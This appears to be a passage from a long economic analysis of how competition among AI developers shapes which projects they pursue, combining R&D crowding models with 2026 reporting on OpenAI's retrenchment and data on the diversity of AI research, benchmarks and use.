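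If governments had steered technology to protect jobs, they might have held back automatic telephone switching, which led to modern telecommunications. Automatic switching displaced many of the women who worked as operators, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less, but young women who entered the labour market later did not suffer lasting harm. The Economic Innovation Group concludes that governments should help displaced workers instead of trying to choose the technology. Such help would be useful however much AI disrupts jobs, but it would not give firms a reason to build more beneficial tools.

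In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans objects to the definition. He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill can make that skill less valuable. Education does the same, yet hardly anyone considers universal schooling bad for workers. Gans argues that economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels, and he finds little connection between many of the nine proposals and any such failure.

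Acemoglu's earlier model provides part of an answer. He agrees that governments are bad at picking successful projects and leaves the choice to firms and scientists. The government would correct only distortions it can measure, such as pollution or differences in markups. It can tax carbon dioxide without knowing which battery design will succeed. He would also have the government support clean research, because a carbon tax alone leaves fossil-fuel technology with the advantage of past research.

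This answer works much better for energy than for AI. Officials can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes, but there is no similar unit for replacing workers. Acemoglu identified automation by a patent class for industrial robots, and no such class separates an AI that helps a clerk from one that replaces the clerk. The 2026 paper describes two phone-based tools that Acemoglu and colleagues guess are technically alike. One guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks, and the other is Amazon's app for monitoring and dismissing delivery drivers. They attribute the difference to intention, and they cannot say which design will prevail.

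A government can avoid this problem by correcting the price of labour instead of judging individual tools. If wages exceed what workers' time is worth elsewhere, a lower tax on employing people brings the firm's labour costs closer to that value, whatever software it buys. However, Acemoglu himself estimates that fixing the automation distortion would gain only about 1%. He measured it with robots, so the figure for AI could be quite different.

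Health care and education need less prediction, because governments already pay for much of both. Governments can pay for AI tools according to healthy years gained or reading scores, and hospitals and schools can test whether a tool works best with more staff or fewer.

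## How rivalry between developers changes what they build

Even without competitors, a developer would not always choose the projects that are best for society, because private returns differ from social returns. Competition changes its choices further, because a project's earnings depend on how many other developers are working on it.

### Two developers and two projects

Suppose two developers each have enough computing power for one project. Project A earns 10, split equally if both build it, and project B earns 4. A developer that expects its rival to build A can earn 5 by also building A, or 4 by building B. Both therefore build A and earn 10 in total, when they could have earned 14 if one had built B. The second developer's 5 comes entirely out of the first one's earnings, so its computing power adds nothing for society.

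Now suppose B is worth 20 to society, but its builder still earns only 4. The developers' earnings haven't changed, so both still build A. Society gets 10 instead of 30, and the loss rises from 4 to 20.

A developer would build B if it could capture more than 5 from it, because B would then be worth more to it than half of A. B would also get built if one developer had an exclusive right to A, because the other would have to settle for B.

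The example leaves out the value that a second attempt at A usually adds. The second attempt may succeed where the first fails, and two sellers tend to charge less than one. But it is worth making only if it adds more than B would, and B would add 4 in the first version of the example and 20 in the second.

### Racing to the easy project

Projects also differ in how long they take. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) identifies two reasons why firms pursue the wrong inventions. Firms race to find easy but less valuable ones, which happens only because they have rivals. They also work on difficult ones when they can keep a larger share of the value, which is appropriability again.

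*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) illustrates the race with a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6. Whichever arrives second is worth half as much, because vaccinated people need less treatment and people with a good treatment are less keen to be vaccinated. The total value is 13 (10 + 3) if the vaccine is found first and 11 (6 + 5) if the drug is. The example assumes that firms earn the full social value of what they invent, so differences in how much of that value they can capture play no part.

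Suppose that the drug is twice as easy to find and that nobody minds waiting. If N firms all work on the vaccine and then on the drug, each can expect 13/N. A firm that starts on the drug alone has a 2/(N+1) chance of finding it before anyone finds the vaccine. It then earns 6 and has an equal chance with everyone else at the vaccine, now worth 5. If the vaccine comes first, the firm has an equal chance at the drug, now worth 3. Its expected earnings are

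2/(N+1) × (6 + 5/N) + (N−1)/(N+1) × 3/N

| Number of firms | Expected earnings from the vaccine | Expected earnings from switching to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.50 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.43 |

When only two firms compete, both keep working on the vaccine, but with four or more, a firm can profit by switching to the drug. A firm with many rivals will probably lose the race for the second invention, so it cares mostly about winning the first, and the drug is quicker to develop. A boom makes this worse because higher rewards attract more firms.

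Bryan and colleagues tested the idea on the first six months of the Covid pandemic, before large government subsidies for vaccines began. Vaccines made up 46% of new projects before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11, 2020, and 19% afterwards. The share that chose a vaccine also fell among firms with experience of both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases, from 76% to 51%, so the drop probably isn't fully explained by the many later entrants who had little experience with vaccines.

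They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines if a planner had assigned projects to maximise social value. Most of that gap arises because firms can't capture the full value of their inventions. If they could, only 10.2% would remain. The main version of the model also ends the race at the first invention, whereas real firms kept working on vaccines after the first treatments arrived. So racing probably distorted the choice of projects, but much less than the difficulty of capturing a vaccine's value did.

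The usual remedies, such as stronger patents or subsidies for all research in a field, can backfire because they attract more firms and intensify the race. Bryan and Lemus warn that patents and prizes may even be worse than no policy, according to an abstract of their paper published by Marginal Revolution (2017). A good policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't, and officials know little about those.

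Bryan and colleagues suggest subsidising only the difficult, valuable projects, letting rivals form joint ventures to pursue them, or having governments promise to pay a vaccine's original value even if a drug arrives first. The promise would keep firms working on the vaccine after the drug appeared. In the four-firm example, though, it would not stop a firm from starting with the drug, because the vaccine would still be worth 10 afterwards.

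### Crowding into the best problems

The two-developer example is closer to the model in Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021). A fixed number of researchers choose among problems whose values they know, and each researcher on a problem has the same chance of solving it first. The winner again earns the full social value of the solution. Even so, too many researchers work on the problems with the highest returns.

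One of their examples has two researchers, a problem worth 3 and a problem worth 1. One researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8. Two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2, which is less than double because they partly duplicate each other's work. If there is only one round of research, society does equally well either way:

- Both on the better problem: 1/2 × 3 = 1.5
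- One on each: 3/8 × 3 + 3/8 × 1 = 1.5

With a second round, splitting up is slightly better, at 2.55 against 2.50 for working on the same problem, because a valuable problem that nobody solves in the first round is still there in the second. But a researcher who expects the other to choose the better problem can earn 1.25 by choosing it too and only 0.90 by taking the lesser one. Both therefore choose the better problem rather than leave it for later, since the other may solve it first.

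When researchers compete across many problems, the number working on each one rises in proportion to its value, above some minimum, but the best number rises only with the square root of the value. In a rough calculation where researchers cannot change problems, the best allocation is worth up to 20% more than the market's. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect much larger losses when researchers can move on to new problems, because each success forces everyone else on that problem to switch at a cost.

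Patents do not solve this crowding, because they give rights over solutions and the crowding happens before anyone has found a solution. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest grants or prizes for work on the less profitable problems. Governments could fund these with a levy on patent profits.

The two theories differ on whether it is wasteful for everyone to work on the same project. In Bryan and Lemus's model, firms don't duplicate each other's work, so the best plan is to put all of them on the most valuable project and then move on to the next. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that firms do duplicate work. Their assumption fits AI better, because developers train similar coding assistants in secret and often have to make the same discoveries separately. In both theories, firms favour projects with a high return per unit of effort, whether it comes from a large prize or an easy problem.

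### How OpenAI narrowed its work in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI launched a separate app for Sora, its video generator, and announced a web browser, shopping inside ChatGPT and a hardware device designed with Jony Ive. Altman compared the approach to betting on a series of start-ups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. He later said that OpenAI was buying enormous amounts of compute and worried that its revenue would not keep up, and that consumer and media products would at least have put the chips to use. Altman said in an interview covered by 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, that this worry now sounds absurd because the industry's revenue grew faster than anyone expected. He took part of the blame for the difficult year that followed.

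Anthropic had made far fewer bets, selling mainly coding tools and office agents to businesses and staying out of audio, image and video generation. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, when OpenAI's was $24 billion, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. OpenAI's executives consider Anthropic's figure inflated because it includes money that Anthropic must share with cloud providers. But this accounting difference can hardly explain how revenue more than tripled in about four months.

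In March, Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, told employees that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI must not be "distracted by side quests". The company would concentrate on coding and business customers.

OpenAI announced the end of Sora on March 24. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A deal that would have brought more than 200 Disney characters to Sora and a $1 billion investment to OpenAI ended before any money changed hands. OpenAI also stopped trying to handle purchases inside ChatGPT and indefinitely halted a planned "adult mode", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026). But it kept testing advertisements, which Axios' *OpenAI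 pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributed to a wish to impress investors before a stock-market listing.

Executives gave scarce compute as the main reason for closing Sora. Altman said on a podcast, "It's always about compute", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, called the closure "a little heartbreaking" in an Associated Press interview carried by WTOP, but said OpenAI needed enough compute for its next model. She also said that about 95% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay nothing. Business customers provided about 20% of revenue in 2024 and 40% by April 2026, and Friar expected their share to reach half by the end of the year.

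Greg Brockman gave the fullest explanation in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for people, and it did not have enough compute even for those. Sora was also a different kind of model from the GPT series, so work on one did little to improve the other. OpenAI kept image generation because it runs on GPT technology.

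Scarce compute would have forced OpenAI to rank its projects even without rivals, but rivalry probably affected the timing and the order. OpenAI moved its compute to the market where Anthropic was growing fastest, much as the second developer joins project A.

However, Sora is a poor example of a valuable project B. Its users were losing interest, and it had drawn complaints about deepfakes and unauthorised videos of public figures. Society may well have gained if Sora's compute was moved to helping people with their work.

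### What happened to science and robotics

OpenAI for Science is a better candidate for B. The group recruited academics and applied OpenAI's models to hard problems in physics, biology and chemistry. In January 2026 it launched Prism, a workspace for researchers. By April 17 OpenAI had split the group among its other research teams, and the group's leader, Kevin Weil, had left. Mint's *OpenAI lost 3 executives in one day as science division shuts down* (2026) reports that OpenAI also closed Prism and moved the Prism team of about ten people to Codex, its coding product.

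OpenAI wanted fewer separate products. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* describes the decision as part of a plan to combine Prism, the web browser and other tools in a single "super app". Saving money can't be the only reason, because ten people cost OpenAI very little. OpenAI continued its scientific work, but scientists lost a product made for them.

Robotics followed a similar path. OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020 and concentrated on language models, then built a new team in 2024. When it ended Sora, it kept the video researchers working on simulations for robots. In November 2026 it disbanded the stand-alone robotics team and moved its members to the main research and product groups (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). OpenAI said this was because general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. It was also under pressure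 to cut costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in a single quarter, and that may have been another reason.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Other companies filled much of the gap OpenAI left in video. Asplund's *Why Sora failed* lists Google and ByteDance, which have large profits from other businesses, and specialists such as Runway and Synthesia. When one developer drops a project because its compute earns more elsewhere, a company with spare cash or a narrower business may find the same project worthwhile. That works for video because people pay for it, but nobody would have the same reason to take over a system that monitors epidemics.

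### When one model serves many uses

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug development, on April 16, the day before Weil announced his departure. Its first partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the equipment maker Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*). Drug companies can pay well, so the launch fits a strategy of focusing on business customers.

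OpenAI later offered the model for less commercial uses. In May it opened access to selected biodefence developers and to US government partners working on public health and pandemics, under a programme described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, has used GPT-Rosalind to speed up vaccine development during an Ebola outbreak, according to Point.md's *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ для выявления биоугроз и подготовки к пандемиям*. Another user tests whether the model can flag dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. In October OpenAI offered selected academic laboratories up to 30 free accounts each for up to 12 months (*OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind*, 2026).

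The October version, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI gave it no extra training. The differences are that it refuses fewer biology questions and that only approved organisations can use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it scored higher than the previous Rosalind in medicinal chemistry (49.6%, up from 28.9%), in genomics (37.7%, up from 16.7%) and on tasks that working scientists had contributed (61.3%, up from 44.0%). OpenAI got these gains from improving its general model.

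In the two-developer example, A and B needed separate compute. But building A might also produce a rough version of B with almost no extra compute. If that version is worth 10 rather than B's full 20, society gets 20 when both developers choose A, and the loss falls by half.

General models can replace some specialised work, but a field that stopped making specialised models would lose some tools it still uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that an internal general-purpose model matched or outperformed specialised ones on many protein design tasks. In a laboratory test, 35 of 322 proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to their targets, with at least one success for each of five targets. But specialised models had proposed the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó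 proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) adds that a study of the specialised model RFdiffusion had reported higher success rates, though the two tests may have filtered candidates and defined success differently. General models also remain clearly weak at predicting the structure of a complete protein.

Competition on price also helps with uses that developers neglect. In his interview, Altman said OpenAI aims to sell the best and cheapest AI and let others build products on it. Suppose a city health department could use AI to search clinic records for early signs of an outbreak. If the search is worth $30,000 a year to the department but costs $50,000, the department won't run it. Once rivals push the cost down to $20,000, the department can run it even if no developer chooses to work on epidemics. The department still has to pay to collect the records and test the system, and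 those costs don't fall with the price of a model.

### Similar scores and different strengths

If rivalry made all developers build the same thing, their models would be getting more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) tested this with ratings from LM Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. The ratings run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover 422 models from 59 organisations. The study concentrates on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

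In one theoretical paper, developers spend money to beat rivals across several abilities. If they are equally good at improving each ability, they can end up with identical models. If one developer is four times as good as its rival at improving the first ability, and the rival is four times as good at improving the second, each may work only on its own strength. But developers with very different strengths can also end up with almost identical models when one ability makes up enough of the score used to rank them. In one of the paper's examples, 65% was enough.

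The ratings show that overall performance has converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap to the leading model shrank by 53% for the 10th-ranked model and by 66% for the 50th. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. A developer's next release typically improved by 4.8 points more in a category for each additional 10 points by which the developer had trailed the leader there.

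The models remained distinct. Google's and Meta's were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations but weaker at coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fell into a different group. Use also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Raman and colleagues calculated how many equally popular developers would produce the same concentration of use, and this number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

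However, the evidence for lasting differences between developers is weaker than the evidence for convergence. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength, only 29 of 104 combinations of a developer and a category stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. The differences between developers' profiles also grew at first and then shrank. Developers tend to improve most where a rival is ahead, as the crowding models would predict, but they might equally do this because their customers want an AI model without weak spots.

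The study also covers only a small part of what developers choose to work on, because all eight categories describe conversations with a chatbot. A developer that abandoned every medical and public-health project could keep the same profile, as long as its chatbot's coding and writing did not change. The study can therefore show that users still have a choice of good models, but not that developers are working on the most valuable problems.

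Because developers compete for rankings, giving a neglected ability more weight in them makes it more rewarding to improve, which may be a cheap way to influence what developers build. For example, a respected test of how well models help nurses could attract effort from several developers at once. This would work only as long as a better score also meant better help for nurses.

### Whether a monopolist would choose better

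A single company that owned all the compute in the two-developer example would build both A and B, because it would earn 14 from the pair and only 10 if it used all the compute on A. Society would get all 30, even though the company would still capture only 4 of B's value.

That result depends on B being the company's second most profitable project. Suppose there is also a project C that earns 4.5 and is worth 4.5 to society. The monopolist would build A and C, which are together worth 14.5 to society, while competing developers would still both choose A, which is worth 10. The monopolist therefore does a little better for society than the rivals, but much worse than the best choice of A and B, which is worth 30. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a similar result in a model by Moraga-González and colleagues, where a merger reduces the crowding into profitable projects but not the neglect of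 socially valuable ones.

Monopoly also creates problems. If B would take 3 in sales away from A, a monopolist that already sells A gains only 1 by building B, while a newcomer would gain the full 4. A monopolist might also buy less compute than two rivals would, because it doesn't fear falling behind. If it had only enough compute for one project, it would build A, as the rivals did. It could also keep prices high, so the health department in the earlier example might never afford its outbreak search.

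OpenAI's early lead gives some idea of what a developer does when competition is weak. According to DT Next, ChatGPT's success in 2022 gave the company a false sense of security that let it pursue a wide range of projects. One team worked on speeding up scientific research, but others worked on a sexually explicit chatbot and a social network for AI videos. Weak competition left OpenAI freer to experiment, and it chose projects that interested its leaders. When it lost its lead, it cut the video network and the science team within weeks of each other.

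Joint ventures would let developers avoid duplicating a project while still competing elsewhere. In April 2020, for example, the rivals Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline agreed to develop a Covid vaccine together. AI developers could jointly build a difficult scientific model and still compete on the price of everything else they sell. But a joint venture has to earn enough to cover its costs, and sharing a project such as a system for monitoring epidemics doesn't bring it more customers.

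## Whether AI work has narrowed, by the measurements

If competing developers crowd into the same projects, AI work should become less varied. This should show up in AI research papers, in the tests developers use to improve their models, in what customers do with AI, and in the topics scientists study with its help. A fall in variety would fit the crowding models, and it would leave fewer alternatives if the favoured method turned out to have a serious flaw. It would not prove that anything had gone wrong, however, since researchers ought to move to a better method when one appears.

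### How to measure variety

Imagine a field with four topics that each take up 25% of its papers. In another field, one topic takes up 70% and the other three take up 10% each. Both fields have four topics, but the 70% field does most of its work on one of them. The Herfindahl index measures this by adding up the squares of the shares:

4 × 0.25² = 0.25

0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular topics that would produce the same concentration. That number is 4 for the even field and 1.9 for the lopsided one.

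The Herfindahl index treats all topics as equally different. The Rao-Stirling index also counts the distance between topics, so a field split between language models and robotics scores higher than one split between two kinds of language model. The Weitzman index uses these distances but ignores how much work each topic gets. If 97% of a field moves to language models while a few people keep working on three very different methods, the Herfindahl index rises sharply but the Weitzman index may hardly change. The Herfindahl index is better for measuring how concentrated the work is, and the Weitzman index for finding out whether alternatives still exist.

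### AI research up to 2020

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) applied all three kinds of measure to AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before publication. A program sorted the papers into topics by finding words that often occur in the same abstracts. After the team removed vague or unreadable topics, 557 remained.

The measures that count shares show variety rising strongly after 2012 and stagnating from 2017. The Weitzman index rose earlier and then mostly levelled off too. The paper mainly found a plateau, with a decline in only some of the checks, though people often cite it as proof that AI research narrowed. The plateau is still surprising, because 60% of all the AI papers appeared after 2018 and thousands of new researchers joined the field without making it more varied.

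Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company-employed authors. The company papers were less varied by every measure. Companies did relatively more work on advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics chips, while universities did more on medical scans, epidemics, and legal and ethical questions.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Among 188 organisations, companies tended to do narrower research than others that published as much, but the difference was statistically significant in only 5 of 18 regressions. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest, along with Google and Microsoft. A focus on deep learning, the method behind today's models, may narrow an organisation's research as much as being a company does. The data also leave out research that companies kept secret.

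Meanwhile, the share of the largest AI models built by industry rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023). The share of papers at leading AI conferences that had an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the cost of deep learning was pricing academics out. These figures measure who does the work but not how varied it is, since companies could in principle build very different models from one another.

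### AI research since 2020

Companies still build most large models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies alone built 87 of them, including 42 from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and universities alone built one. But universities still wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024, while companies wrote 11%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the proportion of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, although other researchers engage with those papers more. University researchers therefore still choose the topics of most papers, even though companies decide which large models exist.

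Many AI researchers have chosen to work on language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of papers featuring language models rose from under 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025. The share featuring diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, rose from about 1.5% to 11% over the same period.

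These conferences also more than doubled in size, from 8,733 papers to 19,800, so the number of papers not about language models rose from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Most older topics now make up a smaller share of papers, but the number of researchers working on them has not fallen. For example, the number of machine translation papers at the main language conference peaked at 64 in 2019 and has held steady since 2022.

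Some topics did shrink outright. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared the number of papers on each topic in 2019–2021 and 2022–2024. Its five fastest-declining topics include classical inference methods and fairness theory (how to stop automated decisions from discriminating). The decline in fairness theory fits the worry that research with little commercial value loses out, but the list also includes the training of deep networks, which companies have good reason to care about.

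A paper about language models can also be about almost any other subject, such as cancer records or court rulings. Keyword counts therefore show that researchers increasingly use the same method, but not that they study fewer problems.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the full text of papers from 2015 to 2025 rather than relying on keywords. It measures how much the vocabularies of pairs of papers differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. In computer science, the average difference fell at a nearly constant rate. The decline began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field's convergence on deep learning and generative AI.

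The result covers all of computer science, and AI makes up 41% of the field's publications, according to Stanford HAI. If a database researcher switches to AI, computer science becomes less varied even if AI research becomes more varied. The decline in variety is therefore good evidence that AI is crowding out other computing research, but weaker evidence that AI research is narrowing.

### What developers test their models on

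Developers use benchmarks to decide what to improve, so a field without benchmarks may get little attention. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labour market. They had a language model match each benchmark task to the tasks and skills listed in a government database of 1,016 occupations. Human checkers agreed with the model about 90% of the time on a sample of 90 tasks.

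Most benchmark tasks were about computing and mathematics, mainly programming. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of employment. Anthropic puts their share at only 4%, which would make the mismatch between benchmarks and employment nearly twice as large.

The neglected fields include well-paid work that people already do on computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but that only 1.4% of benchmark tasks concern management. For architecture and engineering the figures are 71% and 0.7%, and for law 70% and 0.3%. Among skills, the benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment. Dealing with other people is almost absent from the benchmarks, though it is part of most jobs.

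A test with fewer tasks can cover more areas of work. OpenAI's GDPval has 220 tasks and covers 48% of the areas, while WebShop, a test of online shopping, has 12,251 tasks and covers 9%. This way of counting is generous, since an area counts as covered if the test has a single task in it.

Counting tasks is an imperfect measure of effort, because one benchmark can contain thousands of similar tasks while another takes experts months to write. The comparison also leaves out developers' private tests, which may be closer to what customers pay for, as the GDPx benchmark is. Programming skill also carries over to other work, such as reconciling accounts.

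### What customers use AI for

Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models by task and publishes the results, which show whether customers' use has narrowed as well. The ten most common tasks made up 21% of conversations on Claude.ai in January 2025 and 23% that August, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic's new economic primitives reveal who uses Claude for what*. The share rose to 24% in November and fell to 19% in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

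Use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, has become slightly more varied, though some of the change may come from programmers moving to Claude Code, the company's separate coding agent. That move would make Claude.ai use look more varied even if nobody changed what they used AI for.

The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), sorts conversations by what Claude produced, so its figures can't be compared with the earlier series. Explanations are the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and personal guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work make up about a sixth. These figures cover the chat service and Cowork, an agent for office work, but not Claude Code.

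Code would take a much larger share of AI use if use were measured by computing power instead of conversations. A conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens (pieces of text) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses a fifth as many, so one app takes as much computing as about 15 explanations. Work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations also use about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. Pharmacists are an exception, because they earn a lot but conversations about their tasks use very few tokens.

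Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users. Roughly 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, close to those jobs' share of Claude use. Managers made up 23% of respondents, compared with 7% of American employment, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other work. Many respondents said AI lacks judgment and the ability to manage.

Software engineering is the most common use of Claude in almost every country, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, an overview of the 2025 data. Other uses differ by country. Users in Brazil, for example, use Claude for translation and language learning about six times as often as the global average.

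Anthropic's customers are an unusual group, because the company sells mainly to businesses and is best known for coding. OpenAI's figures have a different bias, because *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, not business accounts. It reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) adds that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete or create something at work as outside it. To compare countries, OpenAI counts messages per person, but it excludes countries where it doesn't operate or has too little data.

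People can each use AI for more things without overall use becoming more varied. Suppose one person asks ChatGPT only for recipes and another asks only for code. If they both start asking for recipes and code, each person's range doubles, but together they still use it for the same two things.

Downloads of open models, which anyone can run, are evidence that doesn't depend on either company's customers. In Stanford HAI's data on the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, the three largest categories took about 80% of downloads in both 2022 and 2025, but the leading category's share fell from 57% to 42%. By the Herfindahl index, downloads went from the equivalent of 2.7 equally popular categories to 3.7. Like most of the other data on use, this points to slightly more variety.

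### Scientists who use AI

The strongest claim of narrowing concerns science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a study accepted by Nature, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, from early machine learning to today's chatbots, and found about 311,000.

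Scientists who use AI tend to have more successful careers. They publish three times as many papers a year and receive nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who use it lead their first project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for those who don't. But teams that use AI include fewer junior researchers, about two instead of three. The career advantage may exist because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner. It remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

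To measure the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal-sized batches of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and measured the diameter of each batch. The AI batches were 4.63% smaller in diameter. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

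This comparison doesn't establish the claim in the study's summary that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics". AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than the same number of other papers, but adding them to a field doesn't remove any topics. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to write them. AI papers were also just 0.75% of the total, and a 4.63% difference in diameter can't be converted into a number of lost topics.

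Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular result without building on each other's work. Some may be duplicating that work, as in the crowding models. In their sample, the most similar pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were far more alike than the most similar pairs that did. But there were ten times as many pairs that didn't, so a very close match among them was more likely by chance.

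If AI were already narrowing whole sciences, their papers should be growing more alike. Bekkerman and colleagues found no such change in physics or mathematics. Most of the apparent convergence in medicine and biology, which sped up after 2022 and looked like an effect of chatbots, disappeared once the team removed 105 standard phrases about licences, data and authors' roles. AI-assisted papers could still be narrower than others if they are too few to change the average.

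### Profit or technical ease

Developers may favour programming because customers pay well for it or because a computer can check the result. Since code is both lucrative and easy to check, its popularity cannot show which reason matters more. Fields with only one of these advantages are more informative:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays well** | Software | Management, law |
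| **Pays little** | Mathematical proofs | Personal care |

Management and law get very little attention in public benchmarks, though they should get far more than proofs if profit were the main influence. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers choose tasks more for being easy to describe and score than for their economic value. But many of these designers work at universities and do not sell AI to customers such as law firms, so their choices are weak evidence of how a company uses its own computing power.

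Developers' work on famous theorems also suggests that ease matters, because a proof earns them almost nothing directly. But a company may expect the publicity to attract customers, or the training to improve its models at paid work.

In science, ease seems to be the better explanation. Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI most where data are plentiful, and that a topic's funding priority made almost no difference. A November study by Anthropic fits this. Data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), although the company estimates that it takes 27.6% of their time. The scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis.

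The best evidence for profit as a cause is Klinger and colleagues' finding that companies and universities chose different topics despite having access to the same published methods. Even this comparison doesn't separate the two causes, because an advertising company has both a reason to study advertising and a huge amount of data on it.

To separate the effects of profit and ease of training, researchers would need cases where only one changes. Suppose a health agency doubled what it paid for systems that detect outbreaks, without making their warnings any easier to verify. If developers then moved people and computing power to the problem, profit would be the likely reason. The opposite test is harder because a program that reliably checked contracts would make legal AI both easier to train and easier to sell. Universities could serve as a comparison, as publicly funded trials did in the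 research on cancer drugs. If university researchers moved into legal AI as fast as companies did, ease of training would explain most of the change.

Both tests require knowing how much computing power each developer spends on each field, before and after the change. Developers don't publish this, and Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without even their training code. A yearly breakdown by field would be enough for a first attempt at the tests and would reveal few technical secrets.

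The choice of remedy depends on the main cause. If it is ease, better data and tests could redirect a lot of work at low cost. Wang and colleagues recommend benchmarks that cover more kinds of work, use realistic tasks and score separate steps. Hao and colleagues want AI that helps scientists collect new observations as well as analyse old ones. If the main cause is profit, better tests would do little unless someone also paid for the finished systems.

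## Why competing firms may automate too much

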